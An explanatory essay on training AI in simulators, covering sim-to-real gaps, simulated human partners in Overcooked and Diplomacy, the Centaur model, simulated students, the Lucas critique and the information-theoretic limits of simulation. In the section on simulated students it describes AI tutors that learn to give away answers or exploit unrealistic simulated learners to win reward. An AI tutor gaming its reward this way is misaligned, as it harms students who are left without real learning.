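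Without further measurements, an engineer can adjust a simulator to match every recorded failure and still get the next prediction wrong, because different errors can produce the same failure. Suppose the simulator predicts that a shoved box will slide 50 centimetres, but the real box slides 60. The friction coefficient could be 0.25 instead of the simulated 0.30, or the robot arm could have pushed about 10% faster than commanded. Either correction makes the simulator match that shove, but only one will predict what happens when the arm pushes slowly or the table slopes. The engineer can find the right correction by tilting the table until the box starts to slide. By the textbook law of friction, this happens at about 14 degrees if the coefficient is 0.25 and about 17 degrees if it is 0.30.

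Comparing a policy's scores in simulation and reality is a useful but insufficient check. *X2Real* (2026) rebuilt a real test area in simulation and ran a policy there that was trained only on real data. The policy's simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.84, high enough to help engineers identify which tasks a policy is good at. But the policy did badly in simulation at three tasks requiring precision. It also put a spoon in a bowl differently in the two settings, succeeding in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses its generated scenes both to train policies and to test them. This is convenient, but a mistake in a scene could raise a policy's score in both training and testing.

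Waymo has combined simulation with real experience on a much larger scale. By 2019, according to Construction Physics, its software had driven 10 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation. Both figures had doubled by 2021, so simulation had not replaced real driving. Driving suits this method because a car, like a walking robot, moves over a passive surface, and a good driver avoids touching anything else. The crash figures that Waymo published in December 2023 compared well with those of human drivers, but the cars had also learned from millions of real miles, so we can't tell from the figures how much simulation contributed.

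Engineers can learn from real driving which situations occur, then simulate many variations of them. They can turn one recorded encounter with a cyclist into a thousand in which the cyclist is faster, closer or hidden behind a van. How much this helps with a rare failure depends on whether anyone has recorded or imagined the situation that causes it. A failure that happens on average once in 10 million miles has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of never appearing in 10 million real miles. In 10 billion simulated miles, it would appear about a thousand times if the simulator produced the situation as often as real roads do, but never if the simulator left it out.

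Rare failures are hard to correct even after someone has noticed them. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10 million miles, its engineers have very little data about it, and they can't let the car repeat the mistake to collect more. Cars also share the road with people, whose behaviour engineers can't measure with a simple physical test such as tilting a table.

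## Simulating human psychology

Self-driving cars have trouble with police officers who direct traffic by hand. In his older essay for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argues that an accurate simulation of such an officer would have to include his brain as well as his body. He says much the same about running a company or negotiating a contract, which are hard largely because they require predicting other people. He thinks computers can't simulate people this well because brains are far too complicated and we have far too little data about what is inside people's heads. But a training simulator doesn't have to reproduce everything a person might do, and how much it has to reproduce depends on the task.

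### Four things to predict about people

Suppose a phone company wants to train an AI agent to talk to customers who are thinking of leaving. It builds simulated customers from recordings of past calls. The company might want to predict four things, roughly in order of difficulty:

- *Group averages.* What share of callers will stay if the agent offers them $5 off?
- *Individual choices.* Will this particular caller stay?
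- *Reactions to something new.* How will callers respond to an offer that the company has never made, such as a free month for every friend they sign up?
- *Adaptation.* How will customers behave once they have worked out how the agent treats them, for instance that it gives a discount to anybody who threatens to leave?

A simulator can match group averages exactly and still predict individual choices poorly. If 70% of callers accept an offer, a simulator could make each simulated caller accept with a probability of 70%. The average would be correct, but the simulated choice would match the real caller's only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Predicting that every caller accepts would be right 70% of the time, but would put the acceptance rate at 100%. Neither method can predict how callers would react to the free month, because the recordings contain no reactions to it.

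Adaptation is especially difficult because the behaviour the company wants to predict depends on the company's own policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about governments in 1976, and it is now called the *Lucas critique*. Other economists had used past data to estimate how people respond to things like inflation, then used the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a relationship that held under one policy may not hold under another.

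The simulation lemma assumes that the real probabilities of the next state, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, stay the same whatever policy the engineers choose. If people adapt, the probabilities are instead $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy people have learned to expect. Recordings made under an old policy $\pi_0$ provide information only about $P_{\pi_0}$. As training moves the policy away from $\pi_0$, a simulator that was accurate at the start can become inaccurate without any change to its code.

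### Cooking with a human partner

An AI may need a model of people even when its simulator copies a game's rules exactly. Self-play works in chess because a bad move by the opponent only makes winning easier. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, an AI that assumes a perfect opponent chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative game, an AI that assumes a perfect partner aims for 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible result, if the human makes a mistake.

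They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks block each other, and in others neither cook can make a soup alone.

Carroll and colleagues built a rough simulated partner by training a small network to imitate people, using 12 to 17 recorded games for each of five kitchens. The partner sometimes got stuck repeating a useless action, so they added a rule that made it move at random when this happened. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning to cook with this partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another with a population of other agents.

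In a test with 60 people, the agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two in the rest. Agents trained by self-play had learned habits that do no harm when the partner is a copy with the same habit, but that hindered them with humans. In one kitchen with two pots, they had learned to use only the top one, so while the human filled the bottom pot, they waited for the human to deliver a soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into a human who walked the other way until the human gave in.

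The imitation was least useful in the two kitchens where it modelled people poorly. How the learner uses a model also matters. In simulated tests, an agent that assumed its partner would act exactly like the imitation when planning its moves could get stuck in endless loops when the partner did something else. The agent trained by reinforcement learning had practised with a partner that acted partly at random, which probably made it rely less on any single prediction.

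### Diplomacy with and without human data

The board game Diplomacy provides a cleaner comparison, because the same program did very well in a two-player version and much worse in the full game, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so players who can't guess each other's intentions will fail even if they want to cooperate. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players can't talk and have to communicate through their moves.

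*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by self-play, without data from human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% of the available points over 26 games against top human players (78% after a correction for luck). In the seven-player game, where an average player gets one seventh of the points, or 14.3%, one copy of DORA got only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games. One copy of SearchBot got 1.1% against six copies of DORA.

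DORA had learned a style of play that worked very well among players who shared it. Nothing in the rules favours that style over others, since a second DORA, trained the same way from a different random start, learned an incompatible one. One copy of either program scored only 3 to 8% against six copies of the other. More self-play wouldn't fix this, because neither program can learn from the rules which style people use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares this to language, since a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

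Human games are plentiful in Diplomacy. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had already trained a program on more than 150,000 of them. But a program that starts from human play and then practises freely against itself drifts away from it. Bakhtin and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty. Each simulated player tries to maximise

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

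where $u(\pi)$ is the player's expected score, $\tau$ is a policy trained to imitate people, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's choices depart from that imitation. With a large $\lambda$, the player behaves much like a person. With a small one, it mostly tries to win. The new program, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have various values of $\lambda$ and itself plays with a low one. It therefore treats people as imperfect but not foolish, and tries to play well with them.

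Four programs then played 50 games each in a tournament with 62 people. Every game had one program and six people.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for unusual play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
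| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, which makes it much harder to attribute to luck. BRBot's result is also encouraging for simulated practice, because it finished ahead of most of the humans after training against simple imitations that play worse than the people they copy.

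Anonymity made the program's task easier. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one, so they had little chance to learn how it played and adapt. The tournament therefore tested how well a program handled ordinary human play, but not how well it handled people who had adapted to it.

### Copying a brain

Lee's remark about the police officer's brain raises the question of whether a program could simulate people by simulating their neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. If a simple model stored four bytes for each connection and updated it a thousand times a second, it would need 400 terabytes of memory and $10^{17}$ updates a second. The fastest supercomputers perform more than $10^{18}$ calculations a second, so this crude version is conceivable, although moving so much data between processors would slow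 it down considerably.

Even at full speed, the machine would simulate only one person in real time, which is far slower than an AI can practice chess. The crude version would also leave out most of what is known about neurons, including their shapes, their chemical signals and the changes in their connections when a person learns. Without those changes, a simulated officer couldn't learn and would be of little use for studying adaptation.

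The lack of data is a more serious obstacle than the lack of computing power. Nobody has measured all the connections in any living person's brain, so a simulation with the right number of neurons wouldn't behave like the officer or anyone else. Lee mentions both obstacles, but the lack of data would remain even if computers became a million times faster.

### Predicting choices without copying the brain

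Most researchers who want to simulate people train a model on records of what people did, rather than modeling neurons. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata et al., 2024) did this on an unusually large scale. The team collected data from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, and rewrote it as text. A typical record describes a gambling game, then lists which key a participant pressed in each round and what happened. The team then trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices, and named the resulting model Centaur.

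Binz and colleagues measured each model's success by the probability it gave to the participant's choice. They report average logarithms of these probabilities, which the table converts into typical probabilities. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular experiments.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
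| A familiar experiment with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling game with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one. The second row comes from a spaceship game that other researchers had rewritten to be about magic carpets. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play three kinds of experiment by itself. In one, its simulated participants used a similar mix of learning strategies to real participants, which is better evidence that Centaur can simulate a group than a correct average would be.

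These are good results for group behaviour and fair ones for individual choices. A gain from 57% to 64% is large for psychology, but it is still hard to predict what a particular person will do next, even when the model has seen all of that person's earlier choices in the experiment. The new stories and options test reactions to something new, but only within fairly simple laboratory tasks. Centaur trained on experiments that were already over, so its accuracy on them can't show how people would change their behaviour in response to a system trained on its predictions.

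Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on statistical patterns in the records and made little use of the task itself. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed or changed part of the text. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both without any instructions and with a false instruction to always answer J. When Liu and Ding left only the participant's previous choices, such as a string of Js and Is, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four.

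The false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real participants never received it and so their records contained choices other than J. An intelligent observer reading such a record would also conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction. The test with only the previous choices is more convincing. It shows that habits such as repeating or alternating keys account for much of Centaur's success on some tasks, but not all of it, since Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version.

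A simulator that mainly repeats a person's habits would be poorly suited to training the phone company's agent. It might predict the next sentence of an ordinary call quite well, but the company wants to know how callers respond when the agent does something different. If simulated callers reacted too little to a change in the offer, good and bad offers would look alike.

Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limitations. According to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports criticism that Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. In training, if a simulated customer could remember a 30-digit reference number after hearing it once, the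 agent would never learn that real customers need it in writing.

Some objections are about explanation instead of prediction. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it offers no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same answers by different processes, so matching answers can't show that a model thinks as people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model that behaved like a person under unusual conditions might teach psychologists little.

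Someone who only needs a practice partner can accept much of this and still use Centaur. A simulated customer doesn't have to think like a customer if its responses are right, just as a robot simulator doesn't have to represent atoms. But knowing the mechanism behind behaviour helps predict it in situations that weren't recorded. If the company knows that callers threaten to leave because they want a lower bill, it can work out that a predictable discount will bring more threats. A model that has learned only which words tend to follow which is less likely to predict this before it happens.

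### Simulated students

Developers of AI tutors already use language models to play the students their systems will teach. They can try two explanations on a simulated student from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a real child.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Fourteen used simulated students. Only ten directly measured whether people learned, and only one tested whether they retained what they had learned or could apply it to different material. Adak and colleagues point out that many of the others were not designed to measure learning. Even so, there is far more evidence about how tutors sound than about what students learn from them.

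Suppose a student adds the numerators and denominators of $\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{3}$ and gets $\frac{2}{5}$. The tutor asks whether the answer should be bigger or smaller than a half. A simulated student may reply that it now understands and then solve the next problem correctly, because the language model behind it could already add fractions. A real student may say the same and then repeat the mistake. If the tutor is rewarded when the student gets the next answer right, training in the simulator can reward useless teaching.

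Adak and colleagues list this kind of fake confusion as one of five hazards. Another arises when the same sort of model plays the student and judges the lesson, because the student and the judge may favour the same style of teaching. Teachers in one of the studies they reviewed found simulated students unrealistically attentive and noticed problems with their language, emotions and consistency. In comparisons with real students, simulated students differed in the mistakes they made, how they took part in the conversation and how they learned. Giving a simulated student a more detailed biography doesn't necessarily make the way it learns more realistic.

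The reward can also encourage bad teaching. In one study of tutors trained in simulated conversations, a stronger reward for getting the student to solve the problem immediately also made the tutor give away more answers. Giving away answers may be the best way to get a correct answer within the next minute, and it would work on many real students too, but teaching aims at what students can do without the tutor.

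Adak and colleagues propose checking different kinds of fidelity separately. A simulated student could make realistic mistakes, or get the right share of problems correct for a given level of ability, and still respond unrealistically to a hint. The share of correct answers may be enough for judging which exercises are difficult, but training a tutor requires realistic responses to different hints. Similarly, a simulated patient that volunteers every relevant symptom could be adequate for checking medical knowledge, but it would not teach an AI adviser which questions to ask a worried person who leaves something out.

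AI tutors can work despite these problems. Adak and colleagues conclude from the trials with people that the tutors sometimes improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured and how students use them. In a five-month high school trial, students did better on an unaided final exam if an AI system adapted their sequence of exercises than if the sequence was fixed. Another tutor increased engagement but gave students no significant short-term advantage over reading. Testing on simulated students that measured only engagement would have made both tutors look effective.

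### When a rough model is enough

Engineers can also apply domain randomisation to simulated people, by training a policy with many different partners instead of one accurate imitation. Carroll and colleagues suggested this in 2019, arguing that each partner wouldn't have to be accurate as long as the partners together covered the range of human behaviour. They also considered whether their own imitation had helped only by exposing the agent to more situations, rather than by resembling a person. They thought this unlikely, but proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether self-play would then work better.

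Later researchers tried this, and it helped. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, then combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained a group of agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each agent, so that some partners were clumsy and others skilled. A new agent then practised with all of them. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's actions.

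The agent learned without any human data. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play with it and with agents trained by five other methods, in two kitchens it had never seen. Although agents from four of those methods had trained in those kitchens, the new agent earned significantly higher scores than all the others, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Measurements of its internal state showed that it had learned to infer its partner's skill, much as the Rubik's Cube hand inferred the size of the cube.

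This is the most direct evidence that practice with simulated partners can prepare a system for real people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had reported a success in the ring-shaped kitchen. An agent trained with deliberately different partners scored higher than people averaged with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). Zhang and colleagues' six agents did not include one trained on an imitation of people, so their experiment doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. It also doesn't contradict the results from Diplomacy, where nobody has shown that varied partners alone are enough.

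Overcooked suits rough models of human behaviour because all the players want the same thing, the score measures it exactly, and a collision delays them by only a second or two. If the agent misjudges its partner, it sees the result at once and can do something else. Many everyday tasks are similar. A robot that hands tools to a mechanic needs to recognise which tool he is reaching for, but it doesn't need to understand his broader motives.

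A varied population of simulated partners can still lack preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so every partner produced by self-play makes it. When a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the trained agent spoils it. The partners differed in how they made onion soup, but the training method gave none of them a reason to make anything else. To include such preferences, engineers have to think of them or learn about them from people.

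A rough model of a person is harder to defend in persuasion, teaching and therapy, where success means changing the other person. In a shared cooking task, the simulator can check whether the soup was delivered even if it models the partner badly. But a simulated student both receives the lesson and determines whether it worked, so an error in how the student learns also makes the reward wrong.

### People who learn the policy

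Adaptation can defeat even a company that keeps its simulator up to date. Suppose that 100 customers a month are about to leave the phone company's $30 plan, and that a discount of $d$ dollars persuades $6d$ of them to stay. In the old recordings, only customers who really mean to leave ever threaten to. A simulator based on those recordings predicts that the discount will bring in

$$6d(30-d)$$

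dollars a month, which is highest at $d = 15$, where it comes to $1,350. But once the discount becomes known, contented customers start to make threats as well. If each dollar of discount attracts 20 of them, and they all get the discount, the real result is

$$6d(30-d) - 20d^2.$$

At $15 the company loses $3,150 a month.

Recording new calls and correcting the simulator does not solve the problem if the simulator treats the number of contented callers as fixed. The new recordings contain 300 of these callers, so every dollar of discount now appears to lose money, and the best policy in the simulator is to offer nothing. Once the company offers nothing, the contented callers stop calling, the next set of recordings looks like the original one, and the best policy in the simulator is $15 again. Each simulator matches its recordings perfectly, but the company alternates between $15 and nothing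 and never finds the best discount, about $3.50.

People are harder to simulate than a robot's surroundings because they can change their behavior in response to how they are treated. When engineers correct the friction of a simulated table, the real table stays the same. But a company that offers callers a discount has to model how the number of contented callers depends on the discount. Similarly, Lucas asked economists to model how people form their expectations.

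People began to adapt to their partners even in Carroll and colleagues' short cooking games. In one kitchen, agents trained by self-play always took a particular route to the counter, and people learned to keep out of the way, which improved the inflexible agents' scores. The simulated partner could not learn, so the agent trained with it never practised with a partner who adjusted. Adaptation can therefore make a system perform better than its simulator predicts when both sides are working towards the same result.

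When people's interests conflict with those of a system's operator, they can adapt to the system in ways that make it perform much worse. In two-player Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, but the same team then trained another program to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of the time. An opponent can study a fixed policy to find its weaknesses. People might do this less efficiently than a program that can play thousands of games against it, but a company's customers can share what they learn and have no time limit.

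Carroll and colleagues recommend regularly collecting new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the simulated people on them. They also suggest modeling how people learn. Following this advice, the phone company would offer different discounts in different cities and count how many contented customers begin to call. The experiment would take months, because customers would need time to hear about the discounts.

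## Why a simulator cannot contain facts nobody knows

The phone company had to try its discounts on real customers because the old recordings contained nothing about how contented callers would react to them, and more computing would not have helped. Every simulator almost certainly has this limit, because practice in it can reveal only what already follows from its rules and recordings. How much this limits AI depends on what kind of fact is missing and how else someone could get it.

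### Four kinds of unknown

Suppose a team designs a rocket by launching thousands of simulated ones. There are four kinds of thing the team might not know.

| Unknown | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence of known laws | How high the rocket goes with 5% more fuel | Compute it |
| The value of a known quantity | How long the engine keeps pushing after shutdown | Measure it |
| A starting condition | The wind above the launch pad this morning | Observe it |
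| A missing mechanism | A part that works loose, which the simulator treats as fixed | Notice it, often after a failure |

Simulation alone can supply only the consequences of the rules programmed into the simulator. In chess, those consequences are the only unknowns, apart from the habits of a particular opponent. The rules determine which opening is best, and AlphaZero had to work out more of what follows from them than people had.

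A team can sometimes replace one unknown with another. Friction can depend on the temperature and the flooring, as Ben Recht notes in Theory of Computing Report, so engineers find its value by repeated tests. In principle they could calculate it from the laws that govern atoms, but they would need to know how the atoms of that particular floor are arranged and what dirt lies on top, which is far harder to measure than the friction.

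In an older essay for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee imagines that Xi Jinping wants an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. Even with enough computing power to simulate millions of soldiers and civilians, the AI would need to know how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, how good morale is on both sides, and whether the American public would favour intervention. Lee says an AI can't deduce such facts from first principles. Waymo could check its simulator against tens of millions of miles of real driving, but China can't check a war simulator the same way because it can't hold practice invasions.

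The war game would still have some use. The planners could simulate all eight combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the garrison is large, whether morale is high, and whether the United States intervenes. If the plan failed in every combination where the United States intervened, they would know which question mattered most, though not its answer. Lee also asks whether Taiwan or its allies have weapons that China doesn't know about. This question is harder to include because the planners can't simulate a weapon without some idea of what it does.

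Besides sloshing fuel, Lee's rocket example includes a part that somebody ordered without checking whether it could withstand the temperature, and a step missing from the prelaunch checklist. A program that calculates a rocket's flight normally doesn't model purchasing, so the ordering mistake would never occur in it.

### What went wrong with the Falcon 1

Sloshing really did ruin a rocket's flight in March 2007, on the second launch of SpaceX's Falcon 1. The liquid was oxygen, which the engine needs to burn its fuel. In a statement that Spaceflight Now published a week later, the company's founder, Elon Musk, gave a preliminary account of what had happened:

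1. The first-stage engine tipped the rocket much harder than expected as it shut down. Nobody had known how the engine would shut down in flight.
2. The rocket therefore turned at about 2.5 degrees a second, when the engineers had expected 0.5 at most.
3. As the two stages separated, the first one hit the nozzle of the second-stage engine.
4. The second stage swerved hard to get back on course, which disturbed the liquid oxygen.
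5. The sloshing and the steering system reinforced each other until the stage was flying in a corkscrew. Propellant moved away from the tank's outlet, and the engine shut down about a minute and a half early.

The rocket reached 5.1 kilometres a second and needed 7.5 to enter orbit.

*Falcon I flight* (Bergin, 2007) reports that SpaceX had simulated sloshing and planned for it. The steering system calmed the liquid in the simulations, but the simulations did not include a collision between the stages followed by a hard swerve. The engineers therefore knew about the mechanism in Lee's example. They did not know the force of the engine's shutdown, and they had left out the collision it caused, so better equations for liquid oxygen would probably have given them the same false confidence.

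They could have protected the rocket without knowing any of this. Musk said that with good baffles in the tank, even another collision would not pose a significant risk. Engineers often leave a safety margin for causes of failure they haven't identified, and a simulator can help them work out how large a disturbance a given margin will absorb.

The third flight, on 2 August 2008, failed because of a different unknown value. A new version of the engine cooled itself by passing fuel through channels in its walls. After shutdown, leftover fuel from the channels met a little leftover oxygen and produced a small thrust. The stages separated a second and a half after shutdown, and the first then caught up with the second and hit it. The engineers had allowed for some leftover thrust but did not expect it to last so long, according to the company's statement in Cowing (2008), *SpaceX Determines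 Cause of Falcon 1 Launch Failure*. Musk told reporters that one extra second before separation would have saved the flight (Clark, 2008, *Collision between rocket stages doomed Falcon 1*).

SpaceX had tested this engine on the ground, so a real experiment also failed to reveal the problem. After shutdown, the pressure in the engine was about 10 pounds per square inch, less than the 14.5 of the air around the test stand in Texas, so the leftover thrust barely showed up. The test stand was a poor simulator of a flight in this respect, because space has no air to press back against the engine.

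Other engineers had met both problems decades earlier. According to The Space Review's *All things old are new again*, an Air Force representative asked the manager of the Jupiter missile programme in the late 1950s whether anyone had thought about sloshing. The manager replied that Jupiter didn't have any, but on the next launch sloshing sent the missile out of control. In the 1960s, propellant left in an Atlas missile's cooled engine boiled out and pushed the missile past the warhead it had just released. A Thor missile later ran over its own payload for the same reason. The article says that no one wrote these lessons down.

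This weakens the Falcon 1 as an example for Lee. The people who built the simulator didn't know about the dangers, but others did. An AI that had read every surviving account of a rocket failure might have suggested including those dangers, though it couldn't have learned from failures that nobody wrote about.

### The argument in terms of information

The claim about unknown facts follows from three premises.

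1. Whatever happens in a simulator depends only on its program, the data its builders used, and random numbers.
2. The random numbers have no connection with the unknown fact.
3. A policy that practises only in the simulator learns only from what happens there.

If all three premises are true, what the policy learns can depend on the unknown fact only through the program and the data. Connecting the simulator to a live sensor would make the first premise false, but the sensor would then be measuring the real world.

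Information theory has a precise version of this. Let $W$ be the unknown fact and $D$ everything the builders put into the simulator, including their assumptions. The uncertainty about $W$, written $H(W)$, is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information that $D$ carries about $W$ is the amount by which knowing $D$ reduces this uncertainty on average:

$$I(W;D) = H(W) - H(W \mid D).$$

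Now let $S$ be the complete record of every simulated rollout. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem, says that

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D).$$

To prove it, write the information that $D$ and $S$ jointly carry about $W$ in two ways:

$$I(W;D) + I(W;S \mid D) \;=\; I(W;S) + I(W;D \mid S).$$

The term $I(W;S \mid D)$ is the information about $W$ that the rollouts $S$ add for somebody who already has $D$. It is zero because the simulator produces $S$ from $D$ and random numbers alone. Since $I(W;D \mid S)$ can't be negative, $I(W;S)$ can't exceed $I(W;D)$.

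Suppose a team knows that the friction coefficient between a box and a table is either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability. If the box is shoved at about 1.7 metres a second, it slides 50 centimetres if the coefficient is 0.3 and 30 centimetres if it is 0.5. The team programs its simulator to use one of the two values at random in each rollout. After a million rollouts, the box has stopped at 50 centimetres about half the time, but this only reproduces the odds the team programmed, so both values remain equally likely for the real table.

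Then somebody gives a real box one shove. The result is a little unpredictable, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the box stops at 46. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the odds in favour of 0.3 become

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(46-30)^2-(46-50)^2}{2\times 10^2}\right) = e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$$

to one, so the probability of 0.3 rises from 50% to 77%. On average, a real shove like this one supplies about half a bit of information about the friction, while the million simulated shoves supply none.

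It would be worse if the team had guessed 0.3 and used it in every rollout. All million boxes would stop at 50 centimetres only because the rollouts shared that guess, but their agreement might look like strong evidence.

The inequality is easy to misuse because it doesn't measure the work needed to extract information. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so by this measure AlphaZero's 44 million games gave it no information about chess beyond the rules. Likewise, 17 million lines of proof add nothing to the axioms and definitions they start from. The games and the proof were still useful. The inequality rules out learning from a simulator any fact unconnected to those built into it, but it doesn't limit how useful the consequences of known facts can be.

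### When more recordings do not help

Engineers can improve a simulator by recording a real machine, but some facts may remain undetermined no matter how long they record. Recht describes such a case in a footnote to *Reticulating Splines*.

Let $x_t$ be a robot arm's distance from its correct position at step $t$, and $u_t$ the correction that the controller orders. The next error is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t,$$

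where $a$ describes how the error changes if nobody corrects it and $b$ describes how strongly the motor responds. The engineers know neither number. For safety, the arm always runs with a controller that orders $u_t = -0.5\,x_t$, so

$$x_{t+1} = (a - 0.5\,b)\,x_t.$$

In the recordings, the error halves at every step. The engineers can infer that $a - 0.5b = 0.5$, but many pairs of numbers satisfy that equation, including $a=1$, $b=1$ and $a=1.5$, $b=2$. Arms with these two pairs of values would produce identical recordings, however long they ran.

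The arms behave differently under a stronger controller. The table gives the number by which each step multiplies the error. The error shrinks if this number is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is outside that range.

| Real arm | $u=-0.5x$ | $u=-x$ | $u=-1.5x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=1$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $a=1.5,\ b=2$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| $a=2.5,\ b=4$ | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

With $u=-1.5x$, an error of 1 centimetre on the first arm becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and soon disappears. On the second arm it becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, and keeps growing.

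Suppose the engineers build a simulator with $a=1$ and $b=1$, which matches their recordings perfectly. Training in it would favour $u=-x$, since this removes the whole error in one step. That controller would still work on the second arm, but on the third the error would grow by half at every step. A world model trained on the same recordings would have no better basis for distinguishing the arms, however large its network.

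Adding a small disturbance to the command solves the problem. If the error is 1 and somebody adds 1 to the usual command, the next error is 1.5 on the first arm, 2.5 on the second and 4.5 on the third. *Closed-loop identification*, from the documentation for the engineering software Engee, likewise explains that adding a signal to the controller's command makes it possible to distinguish such values.

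Recht is therefore too pessimistic when he writes that the actual parameters of such systems can't be identified. They can't be if a robot only ever runs under one unchanging controller, as owners of expensive robots may prefer. But deliberately nudging the robot a few times, or changing the controller's strength, can reveal more about its parameters than a year of ordinary operation.

### Whether simulations produce knowledge

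Simulations often surprise the people who write them. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, for example, seekers learned to ride on boxes, which the designers had not intended. Such surprises can happen even if a simulator contains only what people put into it.

Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, argues that surprise in science can come from contact between a theory and new observations, or from combining different parts of what we already know. People usually associate the first source with experiments and the second with simulations. The box riding came from the second source. The program contained the rules for moving boxes and the rules for standing on them, but nobody had considered what they implied together.

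The economist and philosopher Mary Morgan argues in *Experiments versus models* that a model can surprise its makers, but an experiment can also confound them by producing a result their theory cannot explain. This is one reason she gives experiments greater power to teach us about the world. Physicists might have to change their laws if a real electron contradicted them, whereas programmers who saw this happen in a simulation would look for a bug.

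Random numbers don't change this. A Monte Carlo simulation uses them to estimate a result, for example by dealing a million hands of cards to find the odds of a flush. Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments* that such simulations are ordinary inferences from the assumptions in the program, even when the random numbers come from a physical device, and that they "open no new epistemic channels". This argument is the philosophical counterpart of the data-processing inequality.

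Simulations can still teach us something. In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) argues that simulations produce knowledge because they are arguments. A person can accept every premise of an argument and still be surprised by its conclusion.

Another objection is that running the program is only part of a simulation study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's remark that successful studies "do more than compute numbers". Scientists also choose a model, check it and decide what its output implies about the real system. Winsberg is right that this work can add to knowledge, but any new information about the world still has to come from observation or from what the scientists already knew.

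Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, think that simulation is neither inference nor observation. They start with an example of mental simulation. Two glasses have the same height and are filled with water to the same level, but one is wider. If you tip them at the same rate, the wider one spills first. (If both are half full, a glass as wide as it is tall spills beyond 45 degrees, and one a third as wide spills beyond about 72.) People often get this wrong when asked which will spill first, but often get it right when they close their eyes and turn their hands as if they held the glasses. Their knowledge of pouring already contained the answer, but they couldn't get at it by asking themselves directly.

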